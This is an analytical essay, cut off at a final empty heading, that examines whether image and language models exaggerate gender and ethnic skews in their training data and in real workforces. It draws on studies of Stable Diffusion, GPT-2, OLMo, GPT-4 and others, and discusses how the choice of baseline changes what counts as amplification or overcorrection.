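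More recent evidence from Skobelev and colleagues is mixed. They asked four small chat models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families to answer questions from three large social surveys. For three of the models, two of a model's answers to the same question were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two answers from real respondents. After further training on enough of the survey responses with the ordinary log loss, all four models came close to the human level of variety. In a second test, on solutions to programming problems, some models started out too uniform and others too varied, and training moved both toward the human level.

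These results agree with the algebra of the log loss. Fitting a model to data doesn't inherently exaggerate the patterns in the data, and the model matches them more closely as it gets more data. The results also show that when data are limited, a model can either exaggerate or understate those patterns.

Random error does tend to make outputs more uniform, even if it doesn't shift the average. Suppose one training run produces a model that depicts 18% of lampwrights as women, and another produces one that depicts 38% as women. The average is 28%, the same as in the corpus. Averaged over the two models, two lampwrights from the same model will have the same gender about 62% of the time, compared with 60% in the corpus. Skobelev and colleagues show that this effect is never negative, though a consistent error in the other direction can outweigh it.

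### Preference tuning

A *base model* has been trained on a large corpus but not tuned further. The chatbots people use have also gone through *post-training*, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant using example answers, preferences or rewards. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they like, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The algebra of the log loss no longer protects against exaggeration here, because the chatbot is now trained to get a high score rather than to fit a corpus closely.

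*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores favour typical answers. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so they may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper calls this *typicality bias* and derives how much it should concentrate a model's outputs.

Let π₀(y) be the probability the base model gives to an answer y, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. Preference tuning typically looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximize

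> average reward − β × (distance of π from π₀)

The distance is a standard measure called the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. The number β sets how costly it is to move away from the base model. At the best solution, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could gain by moving some probability from one answer to another. Solving for π(y) gives

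> π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose the reward has two parts, the true quality of the answer, u(y), and a bonus for being typical, α log π₀(y). The exponential of (α/β) log π₀(y) is just π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so

> π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that the effect is built into the model. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 70% share becomes 84%. If β is only a fifth of α, then γ is 6 and the share becomes 99%.

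An underspecified prompt can have several equally good answers. A story about a lampwright can be just as good whether the lampwright is a man or a woman, so even a slight preference for the more typical choice could decide which one the chatbot writes.

*Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct to test whether people prefer typical text. The raters gave higher helpfulness scores to answers that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This is good evidence that the preference exists, but some of it may not be a bias. The answers were matched only for correctness, and the more probable ones may also have been clearer.

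The data also weren't about gender or occupations. Extending typicality bias to social stereotypes requires assuming that raters like stereotypical characters the way they like familiar phrases. They might not, and developers can reward the opposite. In the example where a 70% share of men becomes 84%, an extra reward of about 1.7 × β for stories about women would restore an even split, and a larger one would put women in the majority. If women were a minority in the real trade, a majority in the stories would be *overcorrection*, which means that the output departs from the world baseline in the direction opposite to the stereotype. Preference tuning can therefore exaggerate a skew, remove it or reverse it, depending on what it rewards.

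Even without typicality bias, rewards can make answers more uniform. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximizing the average reward, and that the penalty for moving away from the base model only limits it. In the formula above, a small difference in reward between two answers multiplies their relative odds by exp(difference/β), which becomes very large when β is small. More preference data wouldn't remove this effect, because it comes from the goal of maximizing average reward, not from a shortage of examples.

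The effect of preference tuning seems to vary in practice. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study that found it reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In another study they cite, some families of models lost most of their variety before preference tuning, while learning from example answers.

The lost variety may still be recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots for five answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer, the outputs in creative writing were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The chatbots could evidently still produce the less typical answers that ordinary requests rarely brought out.

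### Training on a model's own outputs

Models are trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, some of it collected from the web and some generated by developers for training, so a small exaggeration could grow over time. Suppose a model learns a 70% share perfectly, someone samples from it at a temperature of 0.5, and the next model learns perfectly from those samples. If this repeats, the share goes from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%, even though every model fits its training data without error. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 70% on average.

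Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tried this with a small language model and about 28,000 professional biographies. They trained the model on the human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. After each round they tested how well it could identify people's professions and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women.

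When the model wrote continuations of real opening lines, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. It had already reached 15.8 after one round, before the model had become noticeably worse in general. The model's score on a broad knowledge test had only fallen from 42.1% to 42.0%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. By then the model scored about 25% on the knowledge test, roughly the same as guessing. A separate test of whether the model preferred stereotypical sentences showed no steady increase in either setup. The gap score measures errors in recognizing professions, not the share of women in the biographies the model wrote.

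Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found that bias doesn't always build up when a model works from its own outputs. They repeatedly gave a small version of Gemma its own text as material for new text, without retraining it. On a measure based on the meaning of the text, a low starting bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 over three rounds, and a high one fell from 0.273 to 0.203. They interpret this as a drift toward a level of bias particular to the model, although the two figures were still far apart when the experiment ended. A simpler measure, which counted stereotypical pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low-bias case and barely changed in the high-bias one.

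## Do models exaggerate their own training data?

Researchers need access to a model's corpus to find out whether the model exaggerates it in any of these ways. Companies that sell chatbots mostly keep their corpora private, so the evidence comes from a few open systems, most of them small or old by current standards. Zhao and colleagues' 2017 experiment found that photo-labeling models exaggerated biases in their training pictures, but those models only label existing pictures. The results are less clear for models that create new pictures or text.

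### Stable Diffusion and its training pictures

Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with LAION, the public collection of captioned web pictures it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they randomly sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, then generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used software to classify the people by apparent gender, keeping only pictures with a single clear face and a classification confidence of at least 90%. In a test on 200 pictures, the software's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 98% of the time.

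The generated pictures were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training pictures. This gap doesn't measure amplification alone, because the captions and the requests differed in ways that affect who appears in the picture. The presidents in the captions included the heads of a business association and of Planned Parenthood, and 19.6% of the people in those training pictures were women. When asked for "the face of a president", the model mostly drew national leaders, often American ones, and only 1.4% were women. The formula counts the 18-point difference as amplification, although the comparison is partly between different jobs.

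On average, 59.5% of the captions also indicated the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, while the requests never did.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the training sample by removing the captions that stated gender. They also tried using only the 500 captions closest to each request in wording and meaning. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points for two versions of the model.

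| Training captions in the comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most like the request | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Captions most like the request that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Only the training pictures differ between rows, so about two thirds of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing the generated pictures with the wrong training pictures. The apparent exaggeration fell for all four wordings and in both versions.

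The remaining amplification depended on the wording. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four wordings, it was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why captions say "female mechanic"

A caption writer has little reason to say that a mechanic is a man, because most readers will assume it, but is more likely to mention gender if the mechanic is a woman. In the LAION sample, captions stated gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Across occupations, Seshadri and colleagues found that the more women appeared in an occupation's pictures, the less often the captions said that someone was female (a correlation of −0.46).

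As a result, mechanic captions that don't mention gender go with a different set of pictures from mechanic captions as a whole. Women were 88 of the 500 mechanics in the sample, or 17.6%. Removing the 68% of women and 30% of men whose captions mention gender leaves about 28 women and 288 men, so women are only about 9% of the remaining mechanics.

A model that had learned its data perfectly would then draw a woman about 9% of the time when asked for a mechanic. A researcher who compared those pictures with all 500 training pictures would report almost 9 points of amplification, even though the model had made no error.

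When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was asked for the face of a mechanic, 1.6% of its pictures showed women, 16 points below women's share of the full sample of training pictures. By the calculation above, the captions can account for a little over half of that gap. But when the model was asked for a mechanic "at work", 35.3% of its pictures showed women, about twice their share of the training pictures. One prompt is therefore not enough to establish whether a model exaggerates its training data.

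### Giving the model its own captions

In a further test, Seshadri and colleagues used the sampled captions themselves as prompts and generated ten pictures from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

That figure may understate how much the model exaggerates, because many of the captions stated the person's gender. In those cases, the generated person matched the caption 98.4% of the time, which left little room for exaggeration. Captions that stated no gender provide a better test, and the result for them was 2.05 points. Even those captions can contain clues, such as a beard or a type of clothing, so a request without any clues might produce more exaggeration. Seshadri and colleagues say this experiment gives a lower bound. Both figures are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance.

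These averages also leave out the occupations in which the majority gender changed. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample but between 4.8% and 18.3% of those that version 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt's wording. Among authors, the share of women rose from 42.8% to between 53% and 83.6%. Five occupations switched majorities under every wording in both versions. These reversals are evidence against the claim that the model mirrors its data, though they aren't amplification. Some might disappear with better-matched captions.

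Seshadri and colleagues also could not determine how much of the remaining exaggeration comes from LAION, because Stable Diffusion processes requests using part of a separate model, CLIP, whose training data are not public. They cite an earlier study by Friedrich and colleagues that did find amplification between LAION and Stable Diffusion. That study selected training pictures by how well the pictures themselves matched the request, without relying on captions.

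### GPT-2 without a request

Giving a model no request is one way to avoid a mismatch between requests and training text. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) compared the training data of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 250,000 texts that the medium-sized version of the model had written without a prompt.

In both, they looked for three-sentence passages that mentioned a profession, and counted a passage toward a gender if it contained words for that gender and none for the other. In a check on Wikipedia, these automatic counts ranked eight professions in nearly the same order as human judgments did (a correlation of 0.90).

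GPT-2's output was marginally less gender-biased than its training data. Bommasani and Liang call this surprising because many researchers expect training to increase bias, but it is less surprising given the algebra of the log loss.

Bommasani and Liang found different results inside the model. GPT-2 turns each word into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, that depends on the surrounding text. They trained a simple classifier on passages labeled by people to predict, from the representation of a profession word, which gender, if any, the passage linked to it. By this measure, the representations were more biased than the training data, but much of the extra bias did not appear in the text GPT-2 wrote.

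Bommasani and Liang suggest that such a bias could lie dormant and affect the model's behavior when someone adapts it to another task. That is possible, but the measurement might also have produced some of the difference. They counted words in the texts but used a classifier for the representations, which had to choose one label for each passage and so could have exaggerated the skew. The comparison between the two sets of texts does not have this problem, and it is more relevant to the mirror defence because that defence is about outputs.

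This study makes the cleanest comparison of the four discussed here, but it covers only one small model from 2019. People also rarely use a language model without asking it for something specific.

### OLMo 7B and Dolma

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024, since revised) studied OLMo 7B, a larger language model that responded to prompts. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released the model with its training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also released two versions with post-training, one that had learned from example answers and another that had gone through preference tuning as well.

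For each of 220 occupations, Thaler and colleagues retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. They then generated more than three million texts with the three models, using 23 prompts per occupation. The base model continued unfinished sentences, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the tuned models answered requests to describe someone in the job.

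Their main score is the average distance of women's share from one half across occupations. A score of 0.25 means that occupations are, on average, 25 percentage points from an even split. They also report the average change in women's share from Dolma to each model.

| Source of the text | Average distance from an even split | Change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
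| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference tuning as well | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model's texts were about 10 points further from an even split between women and men than Dolma, a difference that Thaler and colleagues describe as amplification. The preference-tuned model was as far from an even split as Dolma, but in the opposite direction. It over-represented women in most occupations, while Dolma associates only 28 of the 220 occupations with women more often than with men.

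The amplification in the base model was mainly a shift toward men. Women's share fell in every sector except cleaning, including sectors where women had been the majority. In personal care and service, for example, it fell by 5.6 points, which brought the sector closer to an even split and lowered its score from 0.08 to 0.02. A model that exaggerated every stereotype would have raised women's share there. A general tilt toward men still raises the average score, because men dominate most occupations in Dolma.

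Sampling at a low temperature doesn't explain the result. Thaler and colleagues tried four sampling settings, one of which drew words in proportion to the model's probabilities. The settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

### Sentences against whole texts

The OLMo comparison is open to the same objection Seshadri and colleagues raised about Stable Diffusion. A sentence in Dolma can mention "a female carpenter", but the prompts never state a gender. If writers of ordinary text also point out gender mainly when it is unexpected, the corpus count will include mentions of women that a neutral prompt would rarely elicit. Thaler and colleagues cite the Stable Diffusion study but did not repeat its check, which here would mean comparing the outputs only with sentences that resemble the prompts.

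A second problem is that Thaler and colleagues used different counting rules for the corpus and the models' outputs, so the same text could give different results. In the corpus, they counted gendered words in each sentence, including words that might refer to someone other than the worker. In the outputs, they discarded every text that contained words for both genders.

Suppose there are 200 sentences about lampwrights. The lampwright is a woman in 60 of them and a man in 140. Half the sentences in each group also mention a customer, who is equally likely to be a woman or a man. Each sentence uses one gendered word for each person in it.

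| Counting rule | Words or sentences for women | Total | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every gendered word | 60 lampwrights + 50 customers | 300 words | 37% |
| Discard sentences with both genders | 45 sentences | 150 sentences | 30% |

A model that reproduced these sentences exactly would appear to make lampwrights 7 points more male. The figures are invented, so they don't show how large the effect is in Dolma, but the reported drop in women's share was only 8.5 points.

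These two problems probably don't explain everything. Both should make jobs that women dominate look even more female in the outputs, but personal care jobs looked less female. If most of the other people in the texts are men, texts about women would mention both genders more often, so discarding mixed texts could produce a general tilt toward men. The base model might also favor men. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so they are only weak evidence that OLMo 7B exaggerates the gender imbalances in Dolma.

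### What tuning did to the corpus skew

The shift toward women after tuning is too large for the counting rules to explain easily, though the change from unfinished sentences to requests may have contributed. The tuning data don't easily explain it either. Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered associations with occupations in the example answers used to tune OLMo 7B were male. This is more balanced than Dolma, but a model that just copied these answers would still show more men than women.

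The preference data also leaned male, but the accepted answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues report an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Because tuning rewards the first set and penalizes the second, it can push the outputs past the balance found in either. This may explain why the preference-tuned model's outputs included more women than expected from its tuning data, although Thaler and colleagues did not test this directly.

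The same institute's newer OLMo 3 shows a similar shift. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the 7B model at four points in its development. They asked it for short stories about people in 15 occupations and told it to fill in missing details, including gender. A second model then judged each character's gender. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the researchers had specified the gender.

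They report how much each stage raised the odds of a female character compared with the base model. The last column shows the share of characters who would be women after each stage, in an invented occupation where the base model's share is half.

| Stage of training | Odds compared with the base model | Women's share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 70% |
| Preference tuning | 2.77 times | 73% |
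| Rewards for answers that software can check | 3.14 times | 76% |

The first step is the clearest. The margins of error for the three stages overlap widely, so the later stages may have added little.

Tuning did not remove the differences between jobs. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least. A lower temperature also raised the odds of a female character, as one would expect if the model already tended to produce them.

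Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million pairs of requests and replies used in the first stage. Words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, which gives odds of 1.08 to 1, far too small to account for odds of 2.31 to 1 on its own. When a text mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was more often a man.

Whether this counts as bias amplification depends on which of these figures is the baseline. The stories lean toward women much more than the tuning data's vocabulary does, which would be amplification. But the people linked to occupations in the same data are mostly men, so the stories lean the opposite way from that baseline.

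When Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause by checking the gender of people in each occupation, they read only the users' side of the training conversations, but the model learns to write the replies. If the replies contained many more women, the shift could have come straight from the data. They also didn't count occupations in OLMo 3's original training corpus, so the study can't show whether the base model exaggerated its training data.

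### Which part of the data?

The evidence does not support a general rule that generative models exaggerate their training data. The claim that a model reflects its training data is most accurate for models with little post-training, when the text they receive or write resembles the text they were trained on. Critics who cite the original 12.57-point figure for Stable Diffusion as the size of the model's own error overstate that error.

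But a defender who relies on the smaller figures has to specify which data the model reflects. Women are about 18% of the mechanics in the LAION sample and about 9% of those whose captions don't mention gender. Most people who hear that a model "reflects its data" would probably think of all the mechanics. The second group contains so few women partly because caption writers mention a mechanic's gender mainly when she is a woman. A model that matches this group reproduces the assumption that a mechanic is a man unless someone says otherwise, so its pictures show a smaller share of women than the corpus does.

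People who make short, ordinary requests therefore often get pictures that are more skewed than the corpus as a whole, even if the model has learned the captions well. This gives the third premise of the amplification argument some support when the corpus is the baseline, though less than the early figures appeared to give.

The tuned OLMo models' outputs moved toward women while the occupations in the training data still leaned male, so for many jobs the data no longer predicts even the direction of the skew. A developer who defended such a model as a mirror of its training data would be describing it inaccurately, even if the model didn't amplify any bias.

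## Do model outputs exaggerate society?

Researchers can compare a model with society using only its outputs and official statistics, so they can test commercial models whose training data are private. Society is also the baseline most people have in mind when they call a model a mirror.

### Invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent workers in 41 occupations. Each request named a job "in the United States" and asked for a profile that included a name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. The requests didn't ask for a balanced mix, and each started a new conversation, so a model couldn't adjust a profile to balance out earlier ones. The researchers collected 1,000 profiles per job from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other three models. They put the total at over 1.5 million, though these numbers add up to about 1.27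 million. Their baseline was the 2023 figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The table gives the results for gender. The top-1 share is for the median occupation, and the shift is the percentage-point change in women's share for a job where women are about 36% of real workers.

| Model | Top-1 share | Slope minus 1 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | +0.17 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | +0.05 | −7.6 |
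| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | +0.19 | +9.1 |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | +0.18 | +6.9 |
| All four pooled | | +0.17 | −6.1 |

The models produced much less gender variety than the workforce has. The real occupations have an average entropy of 0.66, equivalent to a gender split of about 83 to 17. GPT-4 averaged 0.30 (about 95 to 5), Mistral 0.15 (about 98 to 2), and Gemini 0.45 (about 91 to 9). Gemini came closest, but it still gave more than 90% of the workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 jobs.

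All four slopes show exaggeration, although the researchers count Gemini's as roughly zero. The slopes are small, but the S-shaped curves behind them are much steeper in the middle. Calculated from the paper's coefficients, GPT-4's curve rises from about 16% women in a job that is actually 26% women to about 80% in a job that is 46% women. Between the same two jobs, Gemini's rises only from about 17% to 44%.

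The shifts are harder to interpret. The pooled figure has the opposite sign from three of the four models, and the average of the four shifts is about +5 points. The paper doesn't explain the disagreement, and its text reports that women are overrepresented on average while its pooled table shows the opposite. Gemini's negative shift also depends on the statistical method. It comes from a robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations, whereas the paper's ordinary regression puts Gemini at about 37% women, a point above the real figure. The study is therefore good evidence that most of these models exaggerate the differences between jobs, but poor evidence of a general tilt for or against women.

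In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender in the outputs was the opposite of the real one. In 20 of the 27, the model made a male-dominated job mostly female. All four models did this with chefs, making between 59% and 100% of them women. Three models also did it with chemists and doctors. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality, and 78% of engineers, compared with 15%.

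These cases are overcorrection, and van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers tuned the models for diversity. That fits the shift toward women in the tuned OLMo models, but the researchers had no access to the training of these four models, so they can't confirm the cause. The explanation would also have to account for why all four companies' models reversed the gender imbalance among chefs.

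Reversals were still the exception. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral reversed the real majority in 17 of 123 combinations and matched it in the other 106. Nearly all occupations were also more lopsided in these three models' outputs than in reality, so the models usually amplified the real skew without reversing it.

The same profiles greatly understated another inequality, the pay gap between men and women in the same job. In the occupations with enough data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap was zero in three of the models and $750 in Gemini. This comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, partly because the models often invented workers of only one gender for an occupation.

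### Housekeepers and biologists

Across occupations, the models on average underrepresented White workers by about 31 points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

Part of the White shortfall comes from a difference in how workers are counted. The labour statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a worker can be both White and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. Suppose that among 100 lampwrights, 30 are White and not Hispanic, 40 are both, and 30 are Black. The statistics would show 70% White and 40% Hispanic. A model that reproduced these people exactly but labelled the 40 only as Hispanic would show 30% White, an apparent loss of 40 points. In the study, the four average shifts add up to −11 points instead of zero, so double counting could explain roughly a third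 of the White shortfall.

It probably explains little of the shortfall of Black workers. In the median occupation, about 11% of real workers are Black, but the fitted curves for all four models put the share below 1%. In the models' outputs, Black workers are missing from most jobs and appear mainly in a few, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles. The slope for Black workers is therefore far below 1, although a slope that low would normally mean that the models reduce the differences between jobs.

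Two occupations show the difference between exaggerating a skew and replacing it. About half of American housekeepers are Hispanic, and all four models amplified that share by roughly 48 points, making nearly all the housekeepers in their outputs Hispanic. Among Mistral's biologists, the Asian share was 87 points above the real one and the White share was 84 points below it. Mistral replaced the real majority with another group, perhaps because of a stereotype about scientists, rather than amplifying a skew in the workforce.

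Gemini's results also show that varied outputs can still be inaccurate. Its average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the 1.32 in the labour statistics. But at the median occupation its White share was 44 points too low, the largest such error among the four models.

### Pictures of people at work

Image generators seem to lean toward showing men in general, as well as exaggerating the gender imbalance in some occupations. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion. They made 100 pictures of each of 20 occupations with each generation, using five wordings of the prompt, and had software classify the people by apparent gender. One author checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the software on 48.

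The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between women's share of the pictures and their share of the American workforce. The paper gives averages for all 20 jobs and for the ten it classes as female. The column for the other ten is calculated from those averages.

| Version | Jobs classed as male | Jobs classed as female |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −13.1 | −41.1 |
| 2.1 | −15.4 | −39.8 |
| XL | −16.5 | −45.9 |
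| 3 Medium | −14.8 | −26.0 |

Gupta and Brown describe all these results as bias amplification, but only the first column fits the definition used here. Amplification would have raised women's share of the jobs they dominate, but the models lowered it, often to less than half. Women are 74% of teachers in the labour statistics but 17% of the teachers that version 2.1 drew. For hair stylists, their share fell from 92% in the statistics to 31% in version XL's images.

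A mostly male set of hair stylists technically meets the definition of overcorrection, but nothing suggests that anyone made a correction. A bias toward men across nearly all jobs better explains both columns.

Newer versions did not consistently match the workforce better. On average, version XL matched it least closely and 3 Medium most closely, but 3 Medium depicted 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier versions and 91% in the actual workforce.

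Commercial image generators exaggerated more clearly, though again mainly in jobs that men dominate. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 of them in the summer of 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 75 requests for a person at work and produced one picture per request, apart from ten refusals. The table compares men's share of the pictures with their share of real workers.

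| Type of occupation | Pictures | US workforce | Global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

The models exaggerated men's majority in the first group by about 12 points against the American baseline and 8 against the global one. In the last group, they drew slightly more men than the workforce has, which reduced the skew a little. Contreras's text reports 5.61 points *fewer* men there, but the averages in the paper show about 5.5 points more. The text seems to have the sign reversed, and either way the difference is small enough to be chance.

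Men's share of a job's pictures had a correlation of 0.87 with their share of the American workforce in that job. A correlation that high shows only that the models rank the jobs in about the right order, and it is compatible with any amount of exaggeration. The paper nonetheless takes it to suggest that the models closely mirror society, and a defender of that claim could cite it as evidence.

Contreras also scored each model by comparing how far its pictures and the American workforce were from an even split of men and women. Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score, with 44% more skew than the workforce. It drew men in 96% of the pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 4% of the pictures of stereotypically female ones. Yet men made up 46.7% of its pictures overall, so a test of the total alone would have made it look close to balanced. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the lowest score, with 59%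 less skew than the workforce, so image generators don't have to exaggerate as much as Gen-4 does.

The results for individual models rest on only 25 pictures per type of job, so one picture changes a share by 4 percentage points. Contreras also works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the requests and scored the pictures.

### Which cleaners, where and when?

Any claim that a model exaggerates society depends on which official figures are chosen for comparison, and the choice of job category can completely change the result. Gupta and Brown asked for "a cleaner", but the American statistics have no such category. They list janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) separately from maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%, but still placed the job among the ten they class as female.

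The models drew between 8% and 20% women, which is too low by any of these figures. But the error has a different name in each case:

- Compared with janitors, or with the 46% average, men are the real majority and the models exaggerated it.
- Compared with housekeeping cleaners, women are the real majority and the models reversed it.

The choice also affects one of the paper's main results, that 57.6% of the pictures of female-coded jobs showed men. Without the cleaners, the figure is about 54%. The category matters less for other jobs. Gupta and Brown's baseline for scientists, 48% women, combines physicists, who are about 20% women, with psychologists, who are about 75%. Between 1% and 18% of the scientists the models drew were women, a lower share than even among physicists.

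The choice of country matters too. A request for a picture of an engineer doesn't usually say where the engineer works, and the person making the request could live anywhere. On Contreras's score, Google's Imagen 4 Fast exaggerated the skew of the American workforce by 0.6% but understated that of the global workforce by 2%. Those figures are too close to zero to mean much, but they show that whether a model with a score near zero counts as exaggerating can depend on the country. Global figures aren't necessarily better, since they average over countries with very different workforces. Both of Contreras's baselines are also medians of statistics that four AI models looked up. The request that van der Linden and colleagues used avoids the ambiguity about country by naming the United States.

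The right year to compare against is less obvious. The 2023 figures describe a recent workforce, while training data include books and articles from earlier decades. Suppose women were 25% of lampwrights in 1995 and are 40% now. A model that shows women in 25% of its pictures of lampwrights exaggerates today's skew but matches the 1995 workforce. A developer could fairly say that the model reflects society in 1995, but the mirror defence is a claim about society today.

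The choice of year or category can't explain the largest gaps between the models' outputs and the workforce. No plausible choice would make nearly all American housekeepers Hispanic.

### Pronouns, ages and patients

An accurate labour statistic can still be the wrong benchmark for a model's answer, as in a 2023 test by Kotek and colleagues. Models had to decide whether "she" or "he" referred to a doctor or a nurse, for example. They were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". When the sentence gave the two people names such as John and Mary, the models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun at least 97% of the time, so they could answer without relying on the stereotype when they had better evidence.

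The researchers found amplification for women but not for men. With "she", the models chose stereotypically female jobs more often than either employment figures or people's perceptions would predict, and stereotypically male jobs less often. The evidence that the models followed perceptions more closely than employment is also weaker for "she", where the two correlations were almost equal (0.49 with perceptions and 0.46 with employment), than for "he" (0.67 and 0.50).

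These comparisons treat women's share of a job as the share of answers that should name that job, which isn't quite right. Women are about 87% of American nurses and 46% of doctors. If a sentence mentions a nurse and a doctor and gives no other clue, "she" refers to the nurse about 65% of the time, because 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.46) is about 0.65. A model that answered "nurse" 87% of the time would match the labour statistic for nurses and still favour the nurse too strongly. The models also gave the same answer in all three repetitions 90% of the time, so much of the skew may come from the models always giving the most probable answer.

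Kotek and colleagues also argue that accurately reflecting facts that arose from past bias helps amplify that bias. They mean that people who see stereotypes may absorb them and then discriminate, or choose different careers. This claim is about a model's effects on society, and it could be true even of a model whose outputs matched the workforce exactly.

A model can also produce a difference that barely exists in the real population. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, which also covers the online images described earlier, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model behind ChatGPT, for résumés in 54 occupations. They used men's and women's names matched for popularity and for the age they suggest. Within the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had about 0.9 years less experience.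 When the model chose the applicant's gender, the age gap was 1.3 years.

The American workforce as a whole has no such age gap, but the census data don't give age by gender for each occupation, so women could still be younger than men within many occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women were often older than men within industries, the finest breakdown available. They compared the industry data with Google's images, not with the résumés.

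People can reasonably disagree about whether a picture of a chef should match the workforce. They have less reason to disagree about medicine, where teachers use invented patients, called clinical vignettes, to train students to recognize who gets a disease. Travis Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task, among others, in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024). They found that it exaggerated real differences between groups in how common diseases are. When they asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the model described a Black woman 98% of the time, according to Advisory Board (2023). Emily Alsentzer, one of the researchers, said that the disease is more common among African Americans and among women, but "it's certainly not 98% of all patients". (The figure dates from before a correction to the study in June 2024.)

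This is one of the clearest examples of amplification, because the skew is real and the model greatly exaggerated it. A student who learned from these cases might not consider sarcoidosis when the patient is a white man.

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that when GPT-4 invented 1,000 heart failure patients, 901 were men, although men make up about half of real patients. For high blood pressure, 878 of 1,000 were men, compared with about 49% of real patients. There is almost no real skew to exaggerate, so the model may instead have amplified an old belief that heart disease is a man's problem. The newer GPT-4o still had too many men in 11 of the 15 conditions tested, by an average of 19 percentage points, and too many women in the other four, by an average of 17.

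### Exaggeration, overcorrection and lost variety

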